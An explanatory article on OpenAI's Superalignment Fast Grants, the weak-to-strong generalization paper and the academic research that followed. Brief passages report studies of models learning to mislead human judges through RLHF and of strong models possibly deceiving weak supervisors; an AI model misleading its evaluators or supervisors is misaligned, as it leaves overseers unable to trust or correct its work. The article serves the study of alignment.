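# OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and academic research on weak-to-strong generalization

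## What problem did OpenAI ask outside researchers to work on?

OpenAI asked outside researchers to work on the alignment of superhuman AI, which means getting AI systems much smarter than the people responsible for them to do what those people intend. On 14 December 2023, it announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program for graduate students, academics and other researchers. The announcement, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), also reported the effect it is named after, in which a capable model trained on a less capable model's labels often outperforms that model. OpenAI released open-source code for running such experiments at the same time.

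Nobody had such a system to study in 2023. Engineers had methods for aligning the chatbots of the day, but those methods rely on a person judging the model's output.

### Why current training depends on human judgment

A chatbot begins as a pretrained language model, a network trained to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. Pretraining makes the model very capable but does not make it follow instructions. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to its GPT-3 model.

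OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers to users' requests. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples, continuing the model's training on a small, specialized dataset. Next, the contractors ranked different answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes RLHF in much this way, with a constraint in the last step that keeps the model from drifting too far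 from its starting point.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

However, the training signal comes entirely from the contractors' rankings. If a contractor cannot tell that an answer is wrong, the reward model learns to score similar wrong answers highly, and reinforcement learning produces more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they could check the answers independently. They applied RLHF to two 7-billion-parameter models. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave 10 computing and engineering students ten minutes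 to judge each short program. After RLHF, the judges approved of the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, and of the answers to questions 6.0 or 9.4 points more often, depending on the reward model. Correctness barely improved. In one question-answering run, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

The size of the effect may not carry over to careful experts, because the judges worked under time pressure and, in the programming task, the researchers replaced the reward model with a simple rule that rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. But the models were small, and the tasks were ones that people can do. As work becomes harder to check, the gap between how correct it looks and how correct it is should widen.

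### A team with a four-year deadline

OpenAI had made the same argument when it set up a team for the problem. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced that they would jointly lead a new Superalignment team. They wrote that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI, that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that current techniques will therefore not scale to superintelligence. They thought such systems could arrive within the decade.

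The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the same period. Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the deadline was mid-2027. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got its share of the computing power, and one of them added that nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

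Leike and Sutskever's intermediate goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level, run it at scale, and have it work on aligning its successors. They did not expect their own staff to work out how to align a superintelligence. Leike told Filan that he had in mind a system to which researchers could hand 99% or 99.9% of their tasks. For that to be safe, they first had to align the automated researcher itself. The weakness of RLHF was again a problem, because RLHF, in Leike's words, "fundamentally assumes that humans really understand what the system is doing in detail", and nobody could read and grade the output of what might amount to millions of virtual researchers.

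The announcement listed two ways to get a training signal for work that people cannot judge well. One is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate the output of other AI systems, for example by pointing out errors. The other is generalization, in which people supervise the tasks they can judge and researchers try to understand and control how the model extends that supervision to tasks people cannot judge.

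In his post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike argued that either approach would be enough if it worked perfectly, but he expected a mixture in practice. For example, people could compare a model's answers with AI assistance, and a very strong reward model could then generalize from those comparisons. Relying on generalization bothered him because, on a task nobody can check, developers have to take a "leap of faith" that the model has generalized as they hoped, and a superhuman model could be expected to detect when they are doing so. He still thought the approach was valuable, among other things as a check on models trained in other ways.

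### Small models as stand-ins for people

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which OpenAI released in December 2023, takes the generalization route. It begins with an example in which a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the assistant answered questions about it honestly. Compared with such an assistant, people would be weak supervisors.

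This situation was hard to study because it lay in the future. In his talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, given a few days before the release, Burns (2023), the paper's first author, sorted earlier alignment work into two kinds. Theoretical work addressed the future problem but had no experiments to correct it, and experimental work on current models mostly left out the difficulties that only superhuman models would bring. His team looked for an experiment that anyone could run now and that would share at least one essential feature with the future problem. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model and the superhuman system with a large one, and used the small model's predictions as the large model's training labels.

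It was not obvious whether a large model trained on a small model's predictions would simply learn to reproduce them, errors included, or do better. It might do better because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. For example, a model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked, and rough labels may be enough to bring that out. Burns told his audience that he had found both outcomes plausible.

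For a language task, the team split a dataset of questions with known answers in half. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor or teacher, on the first half with the correct labels. The teacher then answered the questions in the second half, and the team used its answers, including its mistakes, as labels. These labels were probabilities, so if the teacher gave 0.7 for "yes", the training target was 0.7. Next, the team fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half using only the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues call this naive finetuning when it uses no extra technique. Finally, they fine-tuned the large pretrained model on correct labels instead. Its score on a separate test set is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

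The researchers can calculate the ceiling only because they chose tasks whose answers people already know. Nobody could calculate it for a task beyond human ability. The researchers use it to measure results in the laboratory, and it does not help the student.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in size. Pretraining the largest, GPT-4 itself, took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues call a teacher "GPT-2-level" if it is a member of this family about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Their results thus describe what happened between GPT-2-level and GPT-4-level models in 2023. They set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, which reduces the risk that they tuned the methods to the results they reported.

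### The performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a measure that they call the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student that learned from it answers 80%, and the same large model trained on correct labels answers 90%. The student has gained 20 points out of a possible 30, so its PGR is 20/30, or 0.67. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, one that matches the model trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

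PGR measures how much of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling a student closes, so a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. This happened in one of the paper's side experiments, on image recognition. The teacher was AlexNet, an older image classifier, which labeled 56.6% of the test images correctly. The students were simple classifiers that the team trained on top of two larger networks. With the first network, the student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. With the second, the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%.

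### Results on three kinds of task

Plain imitation worked best on language. The team used 22 standard datasets covering subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, and turned each into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of both answers, so that guessing would score 50%. Students nearly always beat their teachers. Even when the teacher was very weak and the student had used many orders of magnitude more computing power, the student recovered more than 20% of the gap, and PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of both the teacher and the student. The rise with student size is more encouraging for superalignment, where the student keeps growing while its human teacher stays the same.

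Results on chess puzzles were mixed. The models saw the moves leading up to a puzzle position and had to generate the best next move, rather than choose between two answers. The team trained teachers on 50,000 puzzles, trained students on the teachers' labels for another 50,000, and tested the students on 5,000. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. For any given teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap, the opposite of the pattern in language tasks.

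The models in the chess experiments had seen many chess games in pretraining and could already solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. In some cases, a strong student that learned from a much weaker teacher did worse than it had before fine-tuning. A positive PGR therefore shows that the student outperformed its teacher, but not that the teaching helped.

The weakest results came from reward modeling, the middle step of RLHF, in which a model sees a conversation and two possible responses and predicts which one a person preferred. The team used OpenAI's own comparison data for ChatGPT. Plain imitation usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size. Of the three tasks, this one most resembles the real problem, since a superhuman assistant trained with RLHF would need a reward model that improves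 on the judgments of the people who supplied the comparisons. Burns and colleagues took the result as evidence that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. That inference depends on the analogy between small models and people, and they named two ways their setup might make the problem look easier than it is.

They also measured how accurately the student predicted preferences, but did not take the last step of RLHF, which is to train an assistant using the student as the reward model.

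### The auxiliary confidence loss

The students in these experiments copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When trained only to imitate its teacher, a student agreed with it more often than the teacher was right, which is possible only if the student repeated some of the errors. The team wanted students to learn the task without the errors, so they changed the training objective.

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from their targets. In plain imitation the target is the weak label. Burns and colleagues added a term, the auxiliary confidence loss, whose target is the student's own prediction, rounded to a firm yes or no:

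loss = (1 − α) × (distance from the weak label) + α × (distance from the student's own rounded prediction)

Both distances are cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The weight α sets how much the student's own predictions count. It starts at 0, so that the weak labels dominate early, and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

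The formula is equivalent to training on a blend of the two targets. Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2. Plain imitation would pull the student up toward 0.7. The new method rounds the student's 0.2 down to 0, and with α at 0.75 the blended target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Training therefore moves the student slightly further toward "no", even though the teacher favors "yes". If the student had also given "yes" a probability of 0.7, the method would have rounded that up to 1, and the blended target would have been 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.925, which is higher than the teacher's 0.7.

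On language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns said in his talk that the teacher's accuracy was about 60% and the student's was over 80%. OpenAI said the resulting GPT-4, supervised by a GPT-2-level model, typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The evidence also suggests that the method works for the reason the team had in mind. Students trained with it agreed with their teachers less, mainly on questions the teachers had got wrong. They were also less prone to a decline the team saw in plain imitation, where a student improved early in training and then got worse as it fitted the weak labels more closely.

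Elsewhere the method helped little or did some harm. It performed slightly worse than plain imitation when teacher and student were close in size, and it did not work on ChatGPT's preference data. By Burns's estimate, it helped on about three quarters of the language datasets. The rounding also depends on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes". The team set the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch of examples fell on either side. Burns and colleagues say that this is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, which rules out most of what people ask a chatbot to write.

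The team found other methods that helped with the two harder tasks, chess and reward modeling. In chess, a small model labeled data for a somewhat larger one, which then labeled data for a larger one still. For reward modeling, they first fine-tuned the student on the text of the conversations and responses, leaving out which response people had preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought it to 30% to 40%, but finding that moment requires the correct labels, so the figure is an upper estimate that a developer could not achieve. Many standard techniques, including stronger regularization and losses designed for noisy labels, did not help.

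### What the team left open

Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept and said they did not recommend deploying them. Their paper ends with a long list of work for other researchers, some of it meant to make the experiment more like the future problem. For example, they proposed checking whether the results are similar when third-grade children supervise the strongest current models. They also wanted methods that work on more than yes-or-no questions.

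Other questions concerned when and why weak-to-strong generalization works. The OpenAI researchers could not explain why it worked so well on language tasks and so badly on reward modeling. They did not know which kinds of teacher error a student is likely to copy, though they had seen that equally accurate teachers with different patterns of error could produce very different students. They also had not tested whether a reward model trained on weak labels would stay accurate once another model was trained by reinforcement learning to score well on it. Leike's post singles out the same gap. Experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which the optimization itself made wrong answers harder to catch, suggest why it matters.

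In the experiment, researchers know the right answers, so they can see how well the student has generalized. A member of Burns's audience asked how they could tell with a superhuman model, when they would have only the weak labels. This may be the hardest question. Burns replied that the field needed "a bunch of science" and guessed that researchers might measure how far the weak labels determine a single way of generalizing. If several students could fit the same labels and still disagree widely on new questions, nobody should trust any one of them.

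## What did the grants offer, and whom were they meant to attract?

OpenAI offered to fund outside research on the questions that Burns and his colleagues had left open and on several other parts of the superalignment problem. It mainly wanted people who were new to alignment. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the post that launched the program, it said that applicants needed no experience in the field and that it was actively looking for researchers who wanted to try alignment for the first time.

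### The terms

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. These grants were for projects of one to two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a funding notice from the University of Technology Sydney. Graduate students could apply for a one-year OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing power and research costs. The $10 million total would have covered five of the largest grants or 66 fellowships, so the number of newcomers it could support depended heavily on how OpenAI divided it.

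Applications closed on 18 February 2024, about nine weeks after the launch. OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks, by 17 March.

In a set of answers for applicants, OpenAI said it expected many applications and advised people to keep theirs short, with links to longer material if they wished. It asked them to describe their background, exactly what they planned to do, and why it mattered for aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). One person could take part in several applications if each one mentioned the others.

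Grant recipients only had to send a brief progress email every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI would invite them to a Slack workspace with other recipients, its own researchers and others working on alignment, and it planned to hold office hours. Regular contact with the people who had set the problem could be valuable to someone entering the field alone, though OpenAI described it as a hope and a plan and did not promise mentorship.

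OpenAI also hoped to pay the fellowship's computing money directly to students instead of through their universities, saying it wanted students, not intermediaries, to decide how to use the computing power. A student whose supervisor worked on something else could then run alignment experiments without drawing on the supervisor's lab budget. OpenAI said it would adapt the arrangement to each student's circumstances, and students who needed more computing power could apply for an ordinary grant. It hoped to continue the fellowship after the first year if things went well.

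OpenAI launched the program "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive and chairman of Google. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team and one of the paper's authors, wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, on his blog For Our Posterity, that he was excited to have made the program happen and grateful to Schmidt for his support. Neither post states how much Schmidt contributed. *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, Best of AI's summary of TechCrunch's report on the launch, describes his share only as "a portion" of the money.

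Tax records do not settle the matter either. OpenAI's nonprofit parent reported $5,023,159 in contributions on its 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, up from $1,611 the year before. The public copy omits the donors' names, and Schmidt could equally have paid later or by another route. The return also shows that the nonprofit gave away $2,641,712 in grants in 2023, so the new program was nearly four times the size of that year's giving.

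### What applicants could work on

OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization first among the research directions it was particularly interested in funding, but the grants were also open to work on other topics.

The second direction was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Most other methods look only at a model's answers. OpenAI asked whether researchers could use this knowledge to build an AI lie detector, a tool that could detect from a model's internal workings that it was outputting something it had reason to treat as false. The third direction was scalable oversight.

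A final entry covered "many other research directions", with examples:

- honesty;
- chain-of-thought faithfulness, or whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer;
- adversarial robustness, or whether a model still behaves well when someone designs inputs to make it misbehave;
- evals and testbeds, which are tests of what models can and tend to do, and controlled settings for trying out safety methods.

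OpenAI did not say how it would divide the $10 million among these areas. A Superalignment grant could pay for work unrelated to weak-to-strong generalization, so the total was not a budget for that research alone.

### The prizes that became grants

A few days earlier, the plan had included separate money for weak-to-strong generalization. In a talk previewing the paper, Burns announced more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on it over the following year, along with $7 million in grants for weak-to-strong generalization and other areas of superalignment. He said more details would follow later in the week.

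The launch post offered $10 million in grants and no prizes. A note now above the transcript of the talk confirms that the prize money went into the Fast Grants and that OpenAI no longer offers the prizes, but it does not explain why or when OpenAI changed its mind. The change may have come late, since Best of AI still refers to people who would receive "grants and prizes" from OpenAI. The note also does not account for a gap of up to $1 million between the two totals, which may just be rounding.

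The change affected who could benefit. A prize pays after the work is done, so it suits people who already have a salary and computers. A grant pays in advance based on a proposal, so a student with neither can begin. Grants were probably better for a program meant to attract newcomers. However, a prize would have been open to anyone who produced a good result, including people whose proposals OpenAI would have turned down.

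Weak-to-strong generalization also no longer had money set aside for it. The $2 million in prizes could have gone only to work on the paper, but within the grant program the same money could go to interpretability or any other topic on the list.

### The case Burns made to academics

Burns told his audience that alignment needed "more people working on this and just doing what they do best". He ended by giving them five reasons to work on weak-to-strong generalization, in what he called a "shameless pitch".

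He first said that the experiments need little computing power and preparation, which he thought made them accessible to academics outside industry. A research group only has to fine-tune existing models, which takes far less computing power than pretraining, and it could start from OpenAI's code.

This was true of the method but less so of OpenAI's main result. The most striking gains came from the widest gaps between teacher and student, with GPT-4 as the student, and OpenAI had not released GPT-4 for others to train. A university group would usually have to work with smaller models and a narrower gap. The auxiliary confidence loss had not helped across narrow gaps, so a group could apply it correctly and see no benefit.

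Burns's second reason was that the problem felt more like normal machine learning research than any other alignment direction he knew of. Like a typical machine learning project, it had widely used datasets, a baseline method (plain imitation) and a score to beat (PGR). Burns said that people could contribute right away without being steeped in alignment, and that expertise from other areas could be extremely useful. He mentioned robustness, the study of models that keep working when conditions change, as a source of ideas.

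Borrowing ideas was not always straightforward, since many of the standard techniques Burns and colleagues tried had not helped. Still, a specialist might know which technique to try next and how to adapt it.

Burns also argued that the problem was interesting in its own right as a question about learning. He said people didn't have to share his concern about alignment to care whether a student can outperform its teacher, when that happens and how to make it happen more often. This considerably widened the pool of researchers who might work on it, since a statistician who thought superintelligence was centuries away, or impossible, could still want to prove a theorem about students and teachers.

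The fourth reason was that progress looked easy. "I think you can do much better than us", he said, because his team had only begun to explore the problem. He had some evidence for this on language tasks, where adding one term to the training objective had made a large difference, but less on reward modeling, where it had not worked. Burns said that reward modeling arguably mattered more and that good weak-to-strong generalization on the tasks most relevant to alignment was "a totally open problem". That could mean that easy gains remained, as he believed, or that the problem was hard.

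The last point was the problem's importance, which Burns gave as his own reason for working on it. He thought that people would need to align superhuman models safely, that this need could easily arise sooner than expected, and that weak-to-strong generalization was one of the most promising ways to meet it. He stated this as his judgment without arguing for it at length.

### Lowering the cost of entry

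Most of these reasons depend on how the team posed the problem. Because small models stood in for people, newcomers could start with ordinary models and data, and could check the answers, without first taking a position on what superintelligence would be like. The code saved them setup work, and the grants could cover salary and computing power.

OpenAI's description of the field served the same purpose. On the application page, OpenAI called the alignment of systems much smarter than people "a solvable machine learning problem", implying that machine learning researchers already had the relevant skills. That claim is contestable, because better machine learning may not be enough if part of the difficulty lies in deciding what people want from such systems, or in knowing whether a method has worked when nobody can check.

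OpenAI had another reason to involve outsiders. When they announced the Superalignment team, Leike and Sutskever wrote in a footnote that solving the alignment problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. Researchers who had run the experiments themselves would be much better placed to judge such a claim and to reject it if it was wrong.

The call reached universities well beyond the few with established alignment groups. Northwestern University (*OpenAI: Superalignment Fast Grants*) and the University of Nairobi (*Superalignment Fast Grants*) both passed it on to their researchers. University offices routinely circulate funding calls, so these notices show who could have heard about the money but not who wanted it.

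An easy starting point can also steer people toward some questions and away from others. Of the work Burns called for in his talk, developing better methods is the easiest for a newcomer, since there is already a score to beat. Making the experiment more like the future problem is harder, because it means asking what future models will be like and where the present setup is misleading.

Burns gave the example that superhuman models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, whereas nobody trains today's large models to predict the mistakes of small ones. A strong student in an experiment may therefore have more trouble copying its teacher's errors than a superhuman model would have copying ours. If so, a method could raise the PGR on every dataset in the paper and still fail when the teachers are people.

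## Who won the grants, and how much of the research did they pay for?

OpenAI funded 50 of about 2,700 proposals, or 1.9%. The University of Virginia reported these figures when it announced an award to Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science there, and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) reported them in a *Research Highlight* on Zhiyuan Li, one of its assistant professors. Both institutions probably got the figures from OpenAI, so they do not really confirm each other. Virginia described the total as proposals, while TTIC described it as applicants. One person could join several applications, so the number of people is uncertain. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives an acceptance rate "below 2%", which fits either description.

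If OpenAI paid out the full $10 million, the 50 winners received an average of about $200,000, near the bottom of the advertised range of $100,000 to $2 million. OpenAI had to turn down at least 96% of applicants regardless of the quality of their proposals, because the money would have covered only 100 awards even at the minimum amount.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote, without giving a source, that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organization, and that OpenAI was publicizing and administering the program.

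### The awards on record

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of winners. As of June 2026, the announcement on OpenAI's website still described the terms and named no recipients. What is public comes from university news pages and from the acknowledgments in papers, where researchers thank their funders. Six awards are on record there:

| Recipients | Institution | Amount | Subject | Where it is on record |
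|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora | TTIC and Princeton | Not stated | Theory of weak-to-strong generalization, and algorithms for it | University news |
| Project of Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan | MIT and Northwestern | Not stated | Theory of weak-to-strong generalization | Paper |
| Chien-Ju Ho | Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 | Using weak human supervision to improve strong models | University news |
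| Yu Meng | University of Virginia | $200,000 | Training on imperfect and changing data | University news |
| Philip Torr's group | Oxford | Not stated | Interpretability | University news |
| Rylan Schaeffer | Stanford | Not stated | Not stated | Paper |

Li and Arora's project is the closest to what Burns had asked academics to do. TTIC dates their award to April 2024. Li said that he and Arora were studying the theoretical foundations of weak-to-strong generalization and hoped to design better algorithms, because OpenAI had found that plain imitation was not enough.

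Ho's project uses people as the weak supervisors. Burns and his colleagues had proposed something similar, with third-grade children supervising a strong model. Washington University in St. Louis' *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* compares the idea to chess, where a lower-rated player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, whose games reach positions the learner will never see. The analogy is loose because the teacher is still the better player. The award very likely came from the Fast Grants program. The university does not name the program, but the amount falls within its range and the subject matches the first item on OpenAI's list.

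Meng planned to study how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent labels, how training should change as knowledge goes out of date, and how training data made by people compares with data made by AI. The first and last topics are close to weak-to-strong generalization, because a weak supervisor's labels are one kind of imperfect data, but his project was not specifically about students that outperform their teachers.

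The Oxford grant supports interpretability research. It pays for Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research, and his ideas formed the core of the proposal. Torr, a professor of computer vision and machine learning, leads the project and supervises Venhoff with Christian Schroeder de Witt.

Schaeffer's award is known only because he credits it in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with 32 other people. The paper is about technical tools for governing AI, such as ways to verify a developer's claims about a model. It explicitly excludes technical work that directly improves the safety of AI systems, which the grants were meant to fund. Schaeffer may have had a grant for other work and thanked OpenAI for supporting his time, so an acknowledgment does not always show that a grant paid for the research in the paper.

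Two of the six awards clearly concerned weak-to-strong generalization. Ho's may have too, and Meng's could be counted on a generous reading. Torr's did not, and the subject of Schaeffer's is unknown.

These six awards are very weak evidence about the other 44. Even if they were a random sample, finding two on weak-to-strong generalization would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with anywhere from 3 to 37 such awards among the 50. They are not a random sample, because only some universities publicize grants, and searching the acknowledgments of papers on weak-to-strong generalization mostly turns up winners who work on it. The true share is therefore probably lower than one in three. Ten awards of average size would have matched the $2 million in prizes that Burns had once announced for this research.

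The winners were mostly the kind of newcomer OpenAI had said it wanted, with experience in a neighboring field. Li's main interest is the theory of deep learning, and Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan had already published together on training models with unreliable labels. Meng had also published on that subject, and their paper cites his 2018 work on classifying text with very little human labeling. On this small record, the grants gave people with relevant skills a reason to apply them to alignment.

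### Research that started before the money

The first outside work appeared before OpenAI had answered its applicants. In February 2024, the month applications closed, Sang and colleagues published a paper that tried to improve weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight and by combining several weak teachers. They therefore did the work without a grant, within about two months of OpenAI's paper.

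The best-documented case of a grant supporting this research is *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, who wrote that an OpenAI "Superalignment Fast" grant had partially supported the project. They released the paper in May 2024, a month after Li and Arora received their award. It contains several theorems about when a student can correct its teacher, a procedure for checking the theorems' assumptions on real data, and experiments. Researchers rarely do all of that in a few weeks, so most of the work probably began before the grant arrived. The three also had other funding, including grants from the US National Science Foundation and a US Defense Department fellowship for Lang. OpenAI's money may have helped them finish the paper or spend more time on it, but it is unlikely to be the reason they started.

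Other projects began later. Virginia's announcement, reposted as *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), is dated 18 September 2024 and describes Meng's project as about to start. Oxford announced its award on 13 November. Universities sometimes publicize a grant months after receiving it, but these two projects probably contributed little to the research published in 2024.

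By then many other people were working on the problem. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, a theory paper from May 2025, cites at least 14 papers by outside researchers on weak-to-strong generalization or weak-to-strong alignment. They cover image recognition, trustworthiness, debate between AI systems and several kinds of mathematical theory. Known grant winners helped write two of the 14. One is the paper by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan. The other, by Li, Arora and several colleagues, proves that the effect can occur even in random feature networks, a simplified kind of network in which only the last layer learns. Its subject and its date, 2025, both fit Li and Arora's grant.

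Two out of 14 is a minimum, because most of the winners are unknown, but the acknowledgments in other papers show that much of the work had ordinary academic funding. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which asks whether strong models might deceive their weak supervisors, acknowledges Chinese public funders and does not mention OpenAI. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) lists Austrian Science Fund support for two of its authors. It appeared in March 2026, about when a two-year grant awarded in spring 2024 would have ended. Others have followed, including *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) in May and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) in October. Papers often appear after their grants end, so these dates do not rule out OpenAI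 funding, but they show that interest in the topic outlasted the program's planned funding.

Grants can also have indirect effects that don't appear in acknowledgments. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds its theory on the framework by Lang and colleagues and explains which kinds of training data make the effect larger. OpenAI's grant therefore contributed a little to this work through that framework, whoever funded it.

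### Research that started before OpenAI's paper

Some of the ideas were older than the Superalignment team. For years, researchers in a field called weak supervision had trained models on cheap, error-prone labels instead of labels written by people. For example, a programmer sorting reviews into positive and negative might write a rule that marks any review containing "incredible" as positive. The rule will often be wrong and will skip most reviews, but a model trained on its labels can be more accurate and can also judge the reviews the rule skipped.

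Researchers had also begun to do this with language models as the source of the labels. Lang and colleagues cite a series of papers, starting in 2021, in which one language model learned from another's answers and often did better than its teacher. The teacher was sometimes the less powerful model, whereas classical knowledge distillation usually trains a small model to imitate a large one. By 2022, Lang, Sontag and two colleagues had published a method for improving a language model's predictions with co-training, in which two models label examples for each other. Co-training dates from 1998, and a result from the original co-training paper is a special case of one of the theorems in the 2024 paper.

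So the basic observation was not new in December 2023, and some of the people who later studied it already knew it from other work. This weakens the case for crediting the grants and, to some extent, OpenAI's paper. It also makes the number of papers on "weak-to-strong generalization" a poor measure of growth, because some of them might have appeared anyway under another name.

The older field had not explained the effect, though, as Lang and colleagues showed with an error guarantee from 2020. In their example, if the teacher is wrong on a fraction α of the questions it answers, the guarantee is only that the student will be wrong on at most 4α(1 − α) of them. If the teacher is wrong on 20%, the student could be wrong on up to 64%. The limit is higher than the teacher's own error rate whenever that rate is below 75%, so the guarantee cannot show that a student improves on a reasonably good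 teacher. Most other theory in the field treated the teacher's mistakes as random noise, which Lang and colleagues argued was wrong because a model that makes a mistake on a given question makes it every time.

OpenAI's paper made this gap harder to ignore because it showed the effect on many tasks and gave researchers a shared way to measure it. Lang and colleagues described their results as a step toward a theoretical understanding of what Burns and colleagues had found.

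### What the paper, the code and the call for proposals contributed

OpenAI's weak-to-strong generalization paper is the best supported of the possible causes of the academic research. Outside researchers began work within two months of its release, before OpenAI had made any grants, and they adopted its name for the effect. Theory papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite OpenAI's announcement of the Superalignment team. These citations are weak evidence, since authors may mention superalignment in an introduction to make a technical result sound important, but the speed of the first responses is hard to explain unless the paper prompted them.

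The research was also cheap, which made a grant less necessary. Lang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on top of an existing language model, using film reviews as data and a rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible" as the teacher. They used GPT-4 only to paraphrase some of the text. An ordinary university group could afford all of this. Much of the later theory needs even less computing power, since its main results are proofs. For such work a grant mostly pays for time, such as a doctoral student's salary or a term without teaching, and theorists can usually get that from other funders as well.

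OpenAI's code helped a different group, and was most useful to people who wanted to repeat OpenAI's experiments with new methods or models. It did little for theorists. Lang and colleagues used a rule as a teacher that takes a few lines to write, so they did not need code for training one language model on another's answers. A large part of the academic work has been mathematical, so the code cannot account for all of it.

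Burns had predicted that people would find the question interesting even if they did not share his worries about superhuman AI. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* supports this prediction. Its impact statement gives the goal as advancing machine learning and mentions no particular consequence for society. That wording is standard for the field, and the researchers may care about alignment privately, but they did not need alignment to justify the paper. People who want to advance machine learning would not have been waiting for an alignment grant to study this question.

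The call for proposals may have had more influence than the money. Applicants had to choose a problem from OpenAI's list, or propose a related one, and explain why it mattered for alignment. OpenAI received about 2,700 proposals and turned down roughly 2,650. Some of the rejected applicants probably continued their projects with other funding, especially where the work was cheap. The call may therefore have prompted research that the program never paid for and that no acknowledgments would record. How often this happened is unknown, and some of those applicants would have done the same research without the call.

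## What did the released code let outsiders do?

Anyone with one large graphics card could use OpenAI's code to run a small version of the weak-to-strong experiment on public models. Outsiders could not use it to check the paper's main result, which depended on GPT-4 and smaller models from the same family that OpenAI had not released.

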